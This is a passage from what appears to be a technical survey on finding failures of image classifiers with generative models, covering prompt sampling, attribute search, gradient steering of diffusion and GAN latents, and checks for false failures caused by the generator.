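A failure is more interesting if it affects more than one network. To study this, Wiles and colleagues captioned the 7,500 photographs in ImageNet-A, a collection of real images chosen because a classifier gets them wrong, and generated up to 1,000 pictures from each caption. After discarding the pictures that the classifier got right and limiting the number per caption, they had 12,332 failures of a ResNet-50 and 9,536 of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Both networks were trained only on ImageNet.

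They then showed these pictures to other classifiers and counted a failure when the true label was not among the top three predictions. A second ResNet-50, trained the same way from different random starting values, failed on 78% of the first set. A second ViT-B/16 failed on 77% of the other set. Near-identical networks thus avoided about a fifth of the failures, so those failures depended on chance differences in training.

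Classifiers first trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection, did better but still failed often. Three of them failed on 39 to 53% of the images the ResNet-50 had failed on and 50 to 61% of those the transformer had failed on, compared with 5 to 9% of ordinary ImageNet images. In a wider comparison, larger versions of a network generally failed less often than smaller ones of the same type.

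Wiles and colleagues tried to trace some of the errors by finding the training images whose features were closest to those of a misclassified image. For a mushroom that the transformer labelled "snail", the ten nearest images all showed snails, with human skin and grass like those in the generated picture. The ten nearest images of mushrooms lacked both. This suggests that the network treated the hand and grass in the generated picture as evidence for "snail", though similarity alone does not show which part of the picture changed the label.

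They also trained a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet plus 80% of the transformer's failures. Its accuracy on the remaining 20% was 88.1%, compared with 5.6% without the extra images, and its ImageNet accuracy fell by only about half a point. Many images in the 80% and 20% portions probably came from the same captions, so the network may have learned those particular scenes rather than how to handle unusual scenes in general.

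### Keeping the pictures that several models get wrong

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) built the *ImageNet-D* test set from mistakes that classifiers shared. They used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate objects from 113 ImageNet categories, varying one attribute at a time across 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials. Typical prompts described a backpack in a wheat field or one made of leather.

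CLIP, which can classify an image by scoring how well it matches a sentence for each label, got about 94% of these pictures right. Zhang and colleagues kept pictures that three versions of CLIP and a ResNet-50 all got wrong. Students and then 679 paid workers checked that the object was recognisable or could at least serve the named object's function. The final set has 4,835 images. One shows a bench in a swimming pool, which CLIP labelled "swimming trunks".

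Models that weren't used to select the images also did badly. Accuracy fell from 67.7% on ImageNet to 12.6% on the selected set for a ResNet-101, and from 68.0% to 21.9% for another version of CLIP. Using more models to select the images made the set harder for new models, although the effect weakened after the fourth.

The low scores mostly reflect the selection. When Zhang and colleagues applied the same rule to ordinary ImageNet photographs, the ones that remained were even harder, and the second version of CLIP got only 11.1% of them right. A score on ImageNet-D therefore doesn't measure how often a classifier fails on objects in unusual places. The unselected pictures would give a better estimate, and CLIP mislabelled only about 4% of those with changed backgrounds.

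Zhang and colleagues also tested models that answer questions about images, asking them to choose between the true label and the wrong label that CLIP preferred. LLaVa scored 49.7% and MiniGPT-4 scored 72.0%, where guessing would give 50%. These scores aren't directly comparable with ResNet-101's 12.6%, because ResNet-101 had the harder task of finding the right label in a long list.

Generated tests can still be hard for newer models. In *SABRE* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly answered 26% of the questions about one set of generated images. In a smaller test of spatial reasoning, all six models got all 20 questions wrong. With so few questions, a model that scores zero could still have a true accuracy of up to about 14%.

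### Testing fewer combinations

Le Coz, Ouertatani and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models*, described pictures of dogs by five attributes: 4 kinds of weather, 7 locations, 2 times of day, 8 colours and 3 viewpoints. This makes 1,344 combinations. They removed impossible ones, such as a sunny night, which left 1,032.

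They tested a vision transformer that decided whether a picture contained a dog and was over 99% accurate on ImageNet's validation images. For each combination, they generated 50 usable pictures with Stable Diffusion 2.1. A picture was usable if CLIP matched it to its own prompt rather than to any of the other 1,031, and some combinations needed hundreds of attempts. Generating the whole set took about 200 hours on one V100 graphics card, or 12 minutes per combination. At that rate, the 1.4 million plain pictures of flies would have taken more than seven months.

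The classifier recognised 98% of white dogs seen from the side on a sunny beach, but only 66% of blue dogs seen from behind on a foggy night in the mountains.

Bayesian optimisation is a way to find the worst combinations without testing them all. It uses the results so far to predict the rest, and tests the most promising combination next. After trying several predictors, Le Coz and colleagues chose a Lasso, which predicts the accuracy of a combination as

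â = β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼzⱼ

where zⱼ is 1 if the combination includes attribute value j, such as "snowing", and 0 otherwise. The weight βⱼ expresses how much that value raises or lowers the accuracy. The Lasso fits the weights to the results so far, with a penalty on their total size that sets many of them to zero. Since there are only 24 attribute values, it can make useful predictions after a small number of tests.

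The search begins with 10 random combinations. It then repeatedly picks the combination expected to fall furthest below the lowest accuracy found so far, generates and classifies its pictures, and updates the Lasso. According to the paper's main text, this found all of the worst 10% of combinations after testing about 40% of the total. A figure caption gives about 300 combinations, which is nearer 30%. The search would therefore take 60 to 80 hours instead of the 200 needed to test every combination. Random selection would have found only 30 to 40% of the worst combinations in that time.

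A genetic algorithm, which recombines the attributes of the worst combinations found so far, came second. Combinatorial testing did little better than random selection. Combinatorial testing picks a small set of combinations that includes, for example, every possible trio of attribute values at least once. It covers the attributes evenly but doesn't use earlier results to choose later tests, so it keeps testing easy scenes.

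Even coverage is more useful for measuring the average effect of each factor. Sarkar proposes a fractional factorial design, a standard tool in experimental statistics. Five factors with two settings each have 32 combinations, but a well-chosen 8 are enough to separate the effects of the five factors from one another. Those 8 can't fully separate these effects from the joint effects of pairs of factors, so the design works best when the factors act independently.

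The Lasso has a similar weakness because it adds up the effects of single attributes. If snow and a white coat are each harmless but together make a dog invisible, the prediction for a white dog in the snow will be too optimistic. Le Coz and colleagues acknowledge that the search can miss a combination that is difficult for different reasons than the others.

The result for each combination also comes from only 50 pictures. If the true accuracy is 90%, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, so some of the combinations that scored worst probably did so by chance. Le Coz and colleagues compared the search methods on one stored table of results, so the same random errors affected every method. Fifty pictures are also too few to reveal rare errors, as with ImageNet's 50 photographs of flies.

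### Language models that propose the descriptions

When errors are clustered first and described afterwards, the images in a cluster may have little in common that a person could name. *FailureAtlas* (2025) attributes this to the features used for clustering, which mix several properties of an image. Several newer methods therefore start with descriptions. A multimodal language model suggests attributes and values that matter for the task, and a program then looks for combinations with many errors. *HiBug2* (2025) works in this order and reports about 500 groups of images on which CLIP makes systematic errors. The combinations are easy to read, but there are so many of them that it becomes a serious concern that some were selected by chance.

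In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) had a language model run the whole investigation. Their system, SAIA, uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet to propose an attribute the classifier might rely on, write small programs that generate or edit pictures, and read the classifier's scores. When SAIA reaches a conclusion, another copy of the language model writes prompts for two sets of pictures of the object, one with the attribute and one without, and the image generator FLUX.1-dev makes them. If the average scores of the two sets are too close, SAIA revises its conclusion and tries again, up to ten times. In one case, it first concluded that a model recognised teddy bears by educational settings, then found that pictures of a child playing with the bear scored highest.

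Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 artificial classifiers with planted faults, such as a bird detector that gives lower scores when there is no beach. SAIA's descriptions improved over successive rounds and predicted the classifiers' scores better than descriptions from simpler methods. They also built ten classifiers that depended on two attributes. Five required both, such as a bench that was wooden and on a beach, and SAIA found both attributes in 80% of cases. For the other five, either attribute was enough, and SAIA found both in only 20% of cases, probably because it stopped after finding the first. These percentages are rough because each group was so small. A similar search for what affects a fly classifier's scores might find the flower but miss the blurred background.

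One of the simpler methods ran ten agents without revision and kept the description that best predicted the classifier's scores on 20 pictures, half of which should score high. This selection can easily mislead, because a description that does no better than guessing has about a 6% chance of being right on at least 14 of the 20, but the best of ten such descriptions has a 45% chance. The final score therefore needs new pictures here too.

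SAIA also examined two widely used models and found that CLIP relies on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers, and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. These findings are plausible partly because a language model can predict them from general knowledge. Li and colleagues warn that this knowledge may bias the search, and SAIA did worse on planted faults that contradicted common associations.

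*SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the dependence on guesses by starting from a tree of concepts that a person supplies. It tests networks against written requirements, for example that a self-driving car must not accelerate when another vehicle is less than ten metres ahead in its lane. In the first round, a diffusion model edits existing pictures to change something broad, such as the whole vehicle in front. A model that answers questions about images then compares the failures with the successes and suggests narrower causes, such as the vehicle's colour or type. The next round changes only those features.

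This order avoids testing every colour when colour makes no difference. It can also add concepts missing from the tree. In the driving example, the search found that changing the vehicle's colour to blue, green or teal consistently led to failures, although nobody had listed teal. Of the vehicle types, trucks caused the most failures. In a separate test on Mars rover pictures, a network meant to detect large rocks failed when the edited scene contained a dust storm, which none of the available photographs showed.

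## Finding failures by steering the generator toward errors

Sampling from a plain prompt produced only one fly labelled "bee" in about 70,000 pictures, partly because the generator received no information from the classifier. Steering uses that information to change the generator's input. A program generates a picture, calculates which change to the input would most increase the classifier's score for the wrong label, makes a small change in that direction and generates the picture again. After several rounds, the classifier may make a mistake that random pictures would almost never have revealed.

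### Why changing the pixels produces noise

It would be simpler to leave out the generator and change the pixels themselves. A picture for ResNet-50 consists of 150,528 numbers, and for small changes the margin m is nearly a weighted sum of them:

m(x + δ) ≈ m(x) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ

Here δᵢ is the change to the i-th number, and gᵢ is the gradient, the rate at which the margin rises with that number. If no number may change by more than ε, the margin rises most when every number changes by ε in the direction of its gradient, for a total gain of ε Σᵢ|gᵢ|.

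Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1, every gᵢ has size 0.001, and ε is 8/255, a typical value. Each change adds only about 0.00003 to the margin, but together they add about 4.7, enough to raise a margin of −2 to about 2.7, a confident "bee". Random noise of the same strength would typically move the margin by about 0.01, because most of its effects cancel.

The most effective pattern depends on the sign of the gradient at each pixel, and these signs need not follow the outlines of objects. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2024) avoids working on pixels for this reason. Its supplement plots the gradient for a photograph of a house finch, with "goldfinch" as the target label. The gradient looks like noise and does not concentrate on the bird.

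### Changing the latent instead

A generator G turns a latent z into a picture G(z). If the program may change only z, every picture it reaches is one that the generator can draw. The search then has the general form

z* = argmin_z [ L(f(G(z))) + λ R(G(z)) ]

where z* is the latent that the program is looking for and f(G(z)) stands for the classifier's scores for the picture. The loss L is a number that falls as the classifier gets closer to the desired mistake. For the fly, it could be s(fly) − s(bee), the margin with its sign reversed. R is a penalty that grows when the picture stops looking like a fly, and λ sets how much this penalty counts. Some methods leave out R and rely on the generator to keep the picture recognisable. The search for misleading poses of a school bus had the same form, with the position and rotation of a 3D model in place of the latent.

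The effect of one latent number on the loss follows from the chain rule:

∂L/∂zⱼ = Σᵢ (∂L/∂xᵢ)(∂xᵢ/∂zⱼ)

The first factor is the noisy pixel gradient. The second is how pixel i changes when latent number j changes. In a good generator, a latent number changes thousands of pixels together, for example by turning the insect or brightening the petals. The sum therefore keeps the part of the pixel gradient that matches a change the generator can make, and filters out speckle patterns that no latent produces.

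### How DiG-IN steers a diffusion model

Augustin and colleagues applied this idea to Stable Diffusion, which works on a compressed version of the picture. After T denoising steps from the starting latent z_T, a decoder turns the clean latent z₀ into pixels. Many samplers, the procedures that carry out these steps, add a little fresh noise each time, so the same start leads to different pictures. DDIM, the sampler in DiG-IN, adds none. One of its steps is

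zₜ₋₁ = √αₜ₋₁ · [zₜ − √(1 − αₜ) ε] / √αₜ + √(1 − αₜ₋₁) ε

where ε is the network's prediction of the noise in zₜ, and the fixed number αₜ determines how much of the latent is picture rather than noise at that step. The fraction subtracts all of the predicted noise at once, which gives a rough version of the finished picture. The last term puts a smaller amount of the same noise back.

Because nothing in this formula is random, the starting latent and the text determine the picture completely. Every operation is also differentiable, so backpropagation can work backwards from the classifier's output, through the decoder and every denoising step, to find how the starting latent and the text should change. This works for any classifier that supplies gradients, and Stable Diffusion needs no further training.

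The text enters the process as an encoding C, a grid of numbers. At each step, the network predicts the noise once with C and once with ∅, the encoding of an empty text, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

ε = ε(C) + w [ε(C) − ε(∅)]

Augustin and colleagues set w to 3. They start from a random latent and the prompt "a photograph of a" followed by the label's name. They then optimise the latent together with a separate copy of C and ∅ for each of the 25 denoising steps, updating everything 15 times. The separate copies let the text change from step to step.

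The step size is 0.025 for the text encodings and 0.00025 for the starting latent. The latent's entries typically have a magnitude of about 1, and 15 updates move each entry by at most about 0.004, so nearly all of the visible change must come from the text encodings.

Augustin and colleagues point out that other researchers use diffusion models to clean adversarial noise from pictures, so the model itself tends to remove it. The lack of such noise here can't be due to having fewer numbers to change. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, one of these encodings has 77 by 768 entries, so 25 copies contain almost 1.5 million, about twice the number of colour values in a picture of 512 by 512 pixels.

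As a precaution, the program also averages the classifier's loss over 16 random crops of each picture, with a little noise added. A speckle pattern that works only at one exact position then loses its effect, while a flower is still recognizable in most crops. For the house finch, averaging over crops moved the gradient from the surroundings onto the bird.

Backpropagation needs the intermediate results from every layer of the network at all 25 steps, which is more than a graphics card's memory can hold. With gradient checkpointing, the program stores only a few of these results and recalculates the others as needed. The gradient remains exact, but the program has to run each step a second time.

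### Pictures that two classifiers disagree about

To find mistakes without choosing a wrong label in advance, Augustin and colleagues use two classifiers, f and g, and search for the picture x that maximises

p_f(y | x) − p_g(y | x)

This is f's confidence that the picture shows label y, minus g's confidence in the same label. Its maximum is 1, reached when f is certain of the label and g rules it out. At least one of them is then badly wrong, although the formula does not determine which.

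In the main experiment, f was a version of CLIP and g was ConvNeXt-B, a network trained on ImageNet. CLIP had not been trained on ImageNet's labels and classified the pictures "zero-shot", using only the labels' names. The table gives CLIP's confidence, then ConvNeXt-B's, for two pictures per label. The real images come from LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned web images, which Augustin and colleagues searched for phrases such as "an image of an arch bridge".

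| Label | What the steered pictures show | Plain prompt | After steering | Real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waffle iron | Waffles | 1.00 / 0.51 and 1.00 / 0.76 | 1.00 / 0.01 and 1.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.18 and 1.00 / 0.02 |
| Steel arch bridge | Stone arch bridges | 0.71 / 0.01 and 0.86 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 and 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.98 / 0.00 and 0.99 / 0.00 |
| Wooden spoon | A spoon on a wooden table | 0.99 / 0.93 and 0.72 / 0.85 | 0.98 / 0.00 and 0.92 / 0.04 | 0.94 / 0.00 and 0.99 / 0.07 |
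| Space bar | The words "space bar" in front of outer space | 0.09 / 0.01 and 0.02 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 and 0.99 / 0.00 | 0.81 / 0.00 and 0.40 / 0.00 |

CLIP makes these mistakes because of how it compares pictures with names. A waffle matches half of "waffle iron", and probably no other name on the list fits it as well. ImageNet has no label for a waffle, so any answer would have been wrong, and the problem is the certainty CLIP assigned to "waffle iron". The stone bridge is the clearest failure, because ImageNet has a correct label for it, "viaduct".

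Steering contributed more to some of these findings than to others. For the space bar, it raised CLIP's confidence from almost nothing to nearly 1. But CLIP already assigned confidences of 0.71 and 0.86 to the two bridges from the plain prompt, while ConvNeXt-B assigned them almost none, so comparing the classifiers on ordinary samples would have revealed this disagreement.

The search of LAION-5B supported the four findings to different degrees. It returned many images that confirmed the errors with bridges and spoons, but only a few that fitted the space bar finding. Some kinds of waffle also led ConvNeXt-B to assign high confidence to "waffle iron", probably because waffles are a spurious cue for that label in ImageNet's training photographs. The search tool uses CLIP to match images with phrases, so it may favour images that fit CLIP's representation of the phrase. The results show that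 the errors occur outside generated pictures, but the search did not measure failure rates.

When Augustin and colleagues replaced ConvNeXt-B with ViT-B, a vision transformer, the search led to the same four kinds of picture. The search did not always succeed; in one run for "wooden spoon", CLIP's confidence ended at only 0.26.

In another experiment, they compared two small vision transformers, one trained normally and one trained to resist tiny pixel changes. They steered the generator to raise the resistant network's confidence and lower the ordinary one's. The pictures kept their shapes but became smooth and cartoon-like. For one koala, the resistant network's confidence rose from 0.79 to 0.86, while the ordinary network's fell from 0.96 to 0.00. Steering in the opposite direction produced richer textures and altered shapes. The resistant network apparently depends more on shape and the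 ordinary one more on texture.

Two networks that did well on ImageNet also differed in small ways. ConvNeXt-B labelled empty wine glasses "goblet", while ViT-B labelled them "red wine", which is also wrong because the glasses contained no wine.

### Directions in a GAN's latent space

DiG-IN produces one picture at a time, and someone has to work out what several of them have in common. Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed looked for general tendencies instead. In their 2022 workshop paper, *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers*, they searched a GAN's latent space for directions along which a classifier performs worse.

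They used StyleGAN2, which converts its random latent into a second one and then into a list of "styles" that control the layers of the network. In the original version, which makes pictures of 1024 by 1024 pixels, this list has 9,088 entries. Each style tends to control one visible property, such as the thickness of a line, so the styles are less entangled than the original latent. For the j-th style, Le Coz and colleagues calculated

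rⱼ = average over s of ∂C_y(G(s)) / ∂sⱼ

where s is the list of styles for one picture, G(s) is the picture, and C_y is the classifier's output for the true label y. A strongly negative value means that raising the style usually hurts the classifier, and a strongly positive value means that lowering it does.

Le Coz and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. They left half of the images clean and blurred and added noise to the other half. A simple network trained on this mixture reached 97% accuracy on the test images. StyleGAN2, trained on the same mixture, generated images with a Fréchet Inception Distance of 1.63 from the real ones. This measure compares the features of generated and real images, and lower is better.

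Of the ten most influential styles, three added noise, three deformed the digit, three covered part of it, and one made it fainter. The values of the top three styles were distributed differently in correctly and wrongly classified pictures, while three randomly chosen styles showed no such difference. The ranking came from gradients, which describe only tiny changes, so this comparison of complete pictures gives it further support.

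To find the point of failure, Le Coz and colleagues started from the average picture of a digit and changed one style until the classifier's probability for the true label fell to 0.50. They also measured accuracy at increasing distances from the average of the correctly classified pictures. Accuracy fell faster for a network trained only on clean digits than for the one trained on the mixture. This is expected, since the first network had never seen noise or blur, so it mainly confirms that the method works. The digits 3 and 9 were harder to recognise than 0 and 7.

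Averaging a style's effect across digits can hide failures. If raising a style hurts the classifier on a 3 but helps it on a 1, the two effects partly cancel, and the style may look harmless. Le Coz and colleagues therefore also ranked the styles separately for each digit. They changed only one style at a time to find the points of failure, and note that changing several at once could reveal more. Handwritten digits are also much simpler than the scenes in ImageNet.

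### Newer ways to steer

Much of the work since 2025 aims to make steering faster or the generated pictures more realistic. *You Only Look One Step* (2025) avoids sending the gradient back through the whole chain of denoising steps. In a test on 13 random ImageNet labels, the method changed the starting latent to make a ResNet-50 give a wrong answer, and it succeeded for most pictures. Methods that used the full chain struggled to carry information from the classifier back to the latent.

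*DASH* (2025) avoids the long chain of denoising steps by using a distilled diffusion model that needs only one. It looks for pictures in which a model that answers questions about images reports an object that isn't there, much as CLIP found waffle irons in pictures of waffles. A language model writes 50 prompts for each object, and the program adjusts their encodings. Pictures generated from the adjusted encodings misled the tested models more often than pictures generated from the prompts alone, and led to more varied errors.

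Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, leave both the latent and the text alone. Their method, HyNeA, attaches a second network to the diffusion model and adds its output to that of the original layers:

new output = F(z) + γ G(z, c)

F is a frozen layer of the diffusion model, G is the matching layer of the added network, and c is a signal derived from the tested classifier's prediction. The strength γ starts at zero, so the first picture is ordinary. HyNeA then trains the added network separately for each picture until the classifier makes the chosen mistake. ControlNet has the same structure, but it learns from pairs of pictures and control signals, and no such pairs exist for failures that haven't been found yet.

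Weissl and colleagues report that HyNeA found 20 to 100% more relevant failures than earlier generators in a similar time. People rated its pictures up to 90% more realistic. HyNeA still backpropagates through the entire sampling process and needs gradient checkpointing, as DiG-IN does.

### Steering compared with sampling

**Access.** Sampling needs only the classifier's outputs, so it also works on a commercial system that accepts images and returns labels. DiG-IN, HyNeA and the StyleGAN2 method need gradients, which usually requires the weights of both the classifier and the generator. Some latent searches work without gradients. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes one that moves an existing image's latent toward examples of other labels and checks when the classifier's output changes. In tests on ten networks and five image datasets, it exposed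 more faults than comparable methods.

**Compute per failure.** One round of DiG-IN runs the sampler forwards twice, the second time because of checkpointing, and then backwards, which usually takes about as long as two forward runs. Fifteen rounds therefore take roughly as much compute as generating 60 ordinary pictures. Ordinary sampling needs 1/p pictures per failure on average, where p is the failure rate, so it takes less compute than steering when p is above about 1.7%. The ResNet-50 labelled crayfish in a net "chainlink fence" at about that rate. Without the net in the prompt, sampling took about 215,000 pictures per failure, and steering would take far less compute even if only one run in a hundred succeeded.

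Steering helps most with rare failures, because it doesn't wait for them to turn up by chance. But it tends to find failures that a series of small changes can reach from the starting picture, so it may need many different starting pictures. It also can't measure how often the classifier fails, because the steered pictures are not a random sample. Even if a hundred runs succeed, the mistake they find may almost never happen without steering.

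A failure found by sampling comes with the prompt that produced it. After steering, the text encodings no longer correspond to any sentence, so a person or a captioning model has to describe the picture. Letting the encodings move away from real sentences can be useful, because the search isn't limited to attributes somebody thought to list.

Steering and sampling work well in sequence. Steering can produce the first picture of a fly that the classifier labels "bee". Someone can then describe the picture as a fly on a flower and sample more images from that description to measure how often the error occurs.

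### When the picture leaves its true class

The easiest way to make a classifier answer "bee" for a picture meant to show a fly is to draw a bee, and nothing prevents this if the program only maximises the margin. In the tests on digits, steering away from "3" often turned the picture into an 8, a 1 or a 5, so the classifier's new answer was reasonable.

The program can also exploit weaknesses of the generator. A GAN is trained on latents drawn from a fixed distribution and often produces distorted pictures from unusual latents. Le Coz and colleagues left out samples very far from the centre because these were of lower quality. Weissl and colleagues found visible flaws and distorted shapes in pictures from earlier steering methods.

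*Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) introduces RiskyDiff, a method designed to address the first of these problems. RiskyDiff gives the diffusion model the label's name and an image embedding, a list of numbers that CLIP uses to summarise a picture. It draws this embedding at random from the range typical of real photographs with the label. A small network, trained on the classifier's mistakes on those photographs, then screens out embeddings that are unlikely to cause an error.

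At each denoising step, RiskyDiff estimates the finished picture x̂ and calculates

S = ℓ(f(x̂), y) + λ h(x̂) · t_y

The first term grows as the prediction of classifier f moves away from the true label y. The second measures the similarity between CLIP's embedding of the picture, h(x̂), and its embedding of the label's name, t_y. RiskyDiff shifts the predicted noise in the direction that raises S, which favours pictures that mislead the classifier but that CLIP still matches to the label. It does this in a single run of the sampler, while DiG-IN repeats the run 15 times.

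Yu and colleagues used RiskyDiff to generate 20 pictures for each ImageNet label. A ResNet-50 mislabelled 71.5% of them, compared with 65.1% for AdvDiffuser and 12.5% for AdvDiff, two earlier diffusion methods. For a vision transformer, the rates were 71.4%, 68.9% and 11.4%. These rates count every picture that did not get the intended label, including any that no longer showed the intended object, so a high rate is good only if the pictures kept their true class. They report that RiskyDiff also did better than the earlier methods at keeping the true class.

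CLIP is a questionable way to check whether generated images still show the intended object. It labeled a waffle as a waffle iron with complete confidence, so a search for unusual waffle irons that used CLIP as a constraint could end with a picture of waffles. The constraint would be especially unreliable when testing CLIP itself. It should come from a model whose mistakes differ from those of the tested classifier, and people still have to check the images.

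*DASH* instead requires the object to be absent. It uses a separate object detector with a very low threshold, so that even a faint sign of the object rules a picture out. This wrongly rejects some usable pictures, but a missed object would make a correct answer look like an error.

Another kind of constraint keeps the latent close to its starting point or to the generator's average. *You Only Look One Step* lets each number in the starting latent change by at most 0.1. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, tested truncation, which restricts a GAN to more typical latents, on digits, clothing and small photographs. Mixing two latents, with a binary search for the best proportion, revealed more faults than random truncation and produced pictures that were more varied and more often valid.

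Such limits can be too strict or too loose. If the latent can barely move, the new picture may differ from the old one only in details that nobody can describe, much like an adversarial perturbation. If it can move further, the search can add a flower or change the light, but it can also turn the fly into a bee.

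## Checking that a failure belongs to the classifier and not to the generator

A search that steers the generator toward "bee" can end with a picture of a bee, and an ordinary prompt for a fly can occasionally produce a bee too. The program then records an error even though the classifier was right. The experimenter has to rule out these false failures before looking for the cause of a mistake.

### What produces a false failure

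A false failure can arise in four ways. Wiles and colleagues met several of them with Imagen.

- The generator draws the wrong object or leaves the right one out. When the prompt asked for a saltshaker with a slice of lemon on its side, Imagen drew the lemon but no visible saltshaker.
- The prompt is ambiguous. A "walking stick" can be a cane or an insect.
- The picture doesn't look like a photograph. Imagen's ladybug in a plastic bag was too unrealistic to pass for one, although the prompt asked for a realistic photograph.
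- Two labels are valid. If the generator adds a plough to a jeep in the snow, "snowplow" is a reasonable answer.

A generator can also distort the failure rate without causing any false failures. Wiles and colleagues looked at 100 pictures of crayfish generated from the plain prompt and found that 9% were blue, whereas an estimated 1 in 10,000 real crayfish is blue. Misclassifying a blue crayfish would still be the classifier's error. But if the classifier got every blue crayfish wrong, its failure rate on the generated pictures would be at least 9% because of a problem that would almost never occur with real crayfish.

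### How many of the errors the generator can explain

To measure how often Imagen generates the wrong object, Wiles and colleagues generated 10 pictures for each of 200 ImageNet labels and inspected all 2,000. In 3.95% of them, the object did not match the label. In 1.45%, it did not even belong to the same WordNet family, as when Imagen produced a maraca instead of an ocarina, a small wind instrument. Their search ignores confusions within a family, so the lower figure is the relevant one.

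Even if the generator draws the wrong object in only 1.45% of pictures, those pictures can make up most of the flagged errors, because a good classifier may err less often than that. Suppose someone generates 100,000 pictures and 1,450 show the wrong object. The classifier labels those objects correctly, so the program flags all 1,450 as errors. If the classifier also mislabels 0.5% of the other 98,550 pictures, that adds about 493 real errors. Generator mistakes then account for 1,450 of the 1,943 flagged pictures, or about 75%.

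In general, if the generator draws the wrong object in a share g of the pictures and the classifier errs on a share e of the rest, the generator's part of the flagged pictures is

g / [g + (1 − g)e]

With the same g and a classifier that errs on 4% of the pictures, this falls to about 27%. False failures are therefore the biggest problem when the classifier's real errors are rare.

The average of 1.45% doesn't apply to every label. Porcupines were the only animals or objects that Imagen got wrong systematically. Its error rate for flies, Persian cats and crayfish must have been below average, because the ResNet-50's total error rates on the plain prompts, which include any pictures of the wrong object, were all below 1%. Ten pictures per label are also too few to find moderate problems reliably. If Imagen gets a label wrong 10% of the time, there is still a 35% chance that all ten pictures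 are correct.

Comparing two prompts removes some of the uncertainty. If Imagen draws the wrong object equally often with and without "on a flower", these mistakes can't explain why the failure rate rises. But Imagen might draw a bee instead of a fly more often when the prompt mentions a flower, if its training data included many photographs of bees on flowers. The inspection of 2,000 pictures can't rule this out, because it covered only plain prompts. The ResNet-50 labelled just 0.72% of the flies on flowers "bee", so even a rare generator mistake could account for these labels.

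The direct check is to look at the pictures labelled "bee". The search stopped after 20 of them, so this takes a few minutes. If none of the 20 shows a bee, the true share of bees among such pictures is probably below 14%. The checker needs to know that flies have two wings and bees have four, and should set aside any picture where the insect is too blurred to identify.

### Classifiers that judge the generator

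Using another classifier to check thousands of pictures is faster than checking them by hand, but it can be unreliable. Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues (2023) found this in *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-Guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search*, which studies the opposite problem, failures of the generator. Their program, SAGE, searches for prompts and latents that make a diffusion model leave out the requested object. It uses image classifiers to decide whether the object is there, and steers the search towards pictures in which they don't detect it. In most of the pictures with a high loss, the diffusion model had drawn the object and the classifier had missed it.

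Liu and colleagues therefore combined several networks with different weaknesses, including a vision transformer and an object detector. These still failed when the style of the picture changed drastically, so they added a classifier that has to recognise objects by shape because it was trained on ImageNet pictures reduced to their edges. In 40 runs on Stable Diffusion 2.1, this raised the share of results that human judges confirmed as generator failures from 32.5% to 77.5%. In the main experiment, which searched the latent space for 20 common kinds of object, people confirmed 80.7%.

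The same combination could help someone test a classifier. If several unlike networks label a picture "fly" and the tested classifier labels it "bee", the picture probably shows a fly. But this filter discards every picture that the other networks also get wrong, and many failures are common to several networks. Someone still has to look at a sample of the rejected pictures, because the most widespread failures may be among them.

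SAGE also showed how much generator faults depend on the model and the prompt's wording. Liu and colleagues generated random pictures of objects that the search had found difficult, using the simplest prompt, "A photo of a" followed by the object's name. The pictures were unrelated to the object in 50.5% of cases for GLIDE, an early diffusion model, 9.2% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.7% for version 2.1.

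Changing a single word in the prompt to a verb could affect the pictures more than the choice of model. Stable Diffusion 2.1 usually drew "a cat and fish" correctly, but when "fighting" replaced "and", 97% of the pictures contained no cat. For a cat chasing a dog, 66% contained no cat. A search that tested descriptions of cats would report "fighting a fish" as a severe systematic failure of the classifier, although the generator had caused it by leaving out the cat.

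### Newer generators

Newer text-to-image models follow prompts more closely than the ones used in these experiments, which should reduce the number of wrong objects. But their pictures aren't necessarily a better substitute for photographs, according to Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*. They generated pictures for 200 ImageNet labels with each of thirteen open models released between 2022 and 2025, then trained a ResNet-50 on each model's pictures alone and tested it on real photographs. When the prompt was just the label's name, classifiers trained on pictures from newer models tended to do worse.

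To find out why, they repeated the training with some information removed. One classifier was trained only on depth maps, which show how far away each point is and contain no colour or texture. Another could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to reveal an object's shape. The gap between training on generated and real images was much smaller for the depth maps, so the generators apparently get shapes right more often than textures. The generators also reproduced fine detail less faithfully than coarse structure.

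An unrealistic texture could make a classifier get a generated picture wrong even if it would get a photograph of the same scene right. Comparing the results with those from a plain prompt controls for this only if the texture is equally unrealistic in both sets of pictures. If the generator draws flies on flowers in a smoother, more decorative style than in the plain-prompt pictures, the style may contribute to the errors.

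Adamkiewicz and colleagues also measured diversity with two quantities, density and coverage. Both use a small neighbourhood around each real image in CLIP's feature space. Density counts how many generated images fall into these neighbourhoods, and coverage is the share of real images with at least one generated image in their neighbourhood. A generator that produces the same perfect fly a thousand times could have high density and very low coverage. Adamkiewicz and colleagues concluded that newer models concentrate on a narrow range of attractive pictures and cover the real ones less well. Detailed prompts made the pictures more useful for training but less varied.

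When a generator's pictures have low coverage, a search will miss failures. If the generator almost always draws a sharp fly in the middle of the picture, a plain prompt won't reveal mistakes on small or blurred flies. The study measured how well the pictures work as training data, which is only indirect evidence of how well they work for testing, and it left out closed commercial models. Its results are still a reason to ask for variety explicitly and not to assume that the newest generator is the best one for testing.

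### Repeating the test with other images

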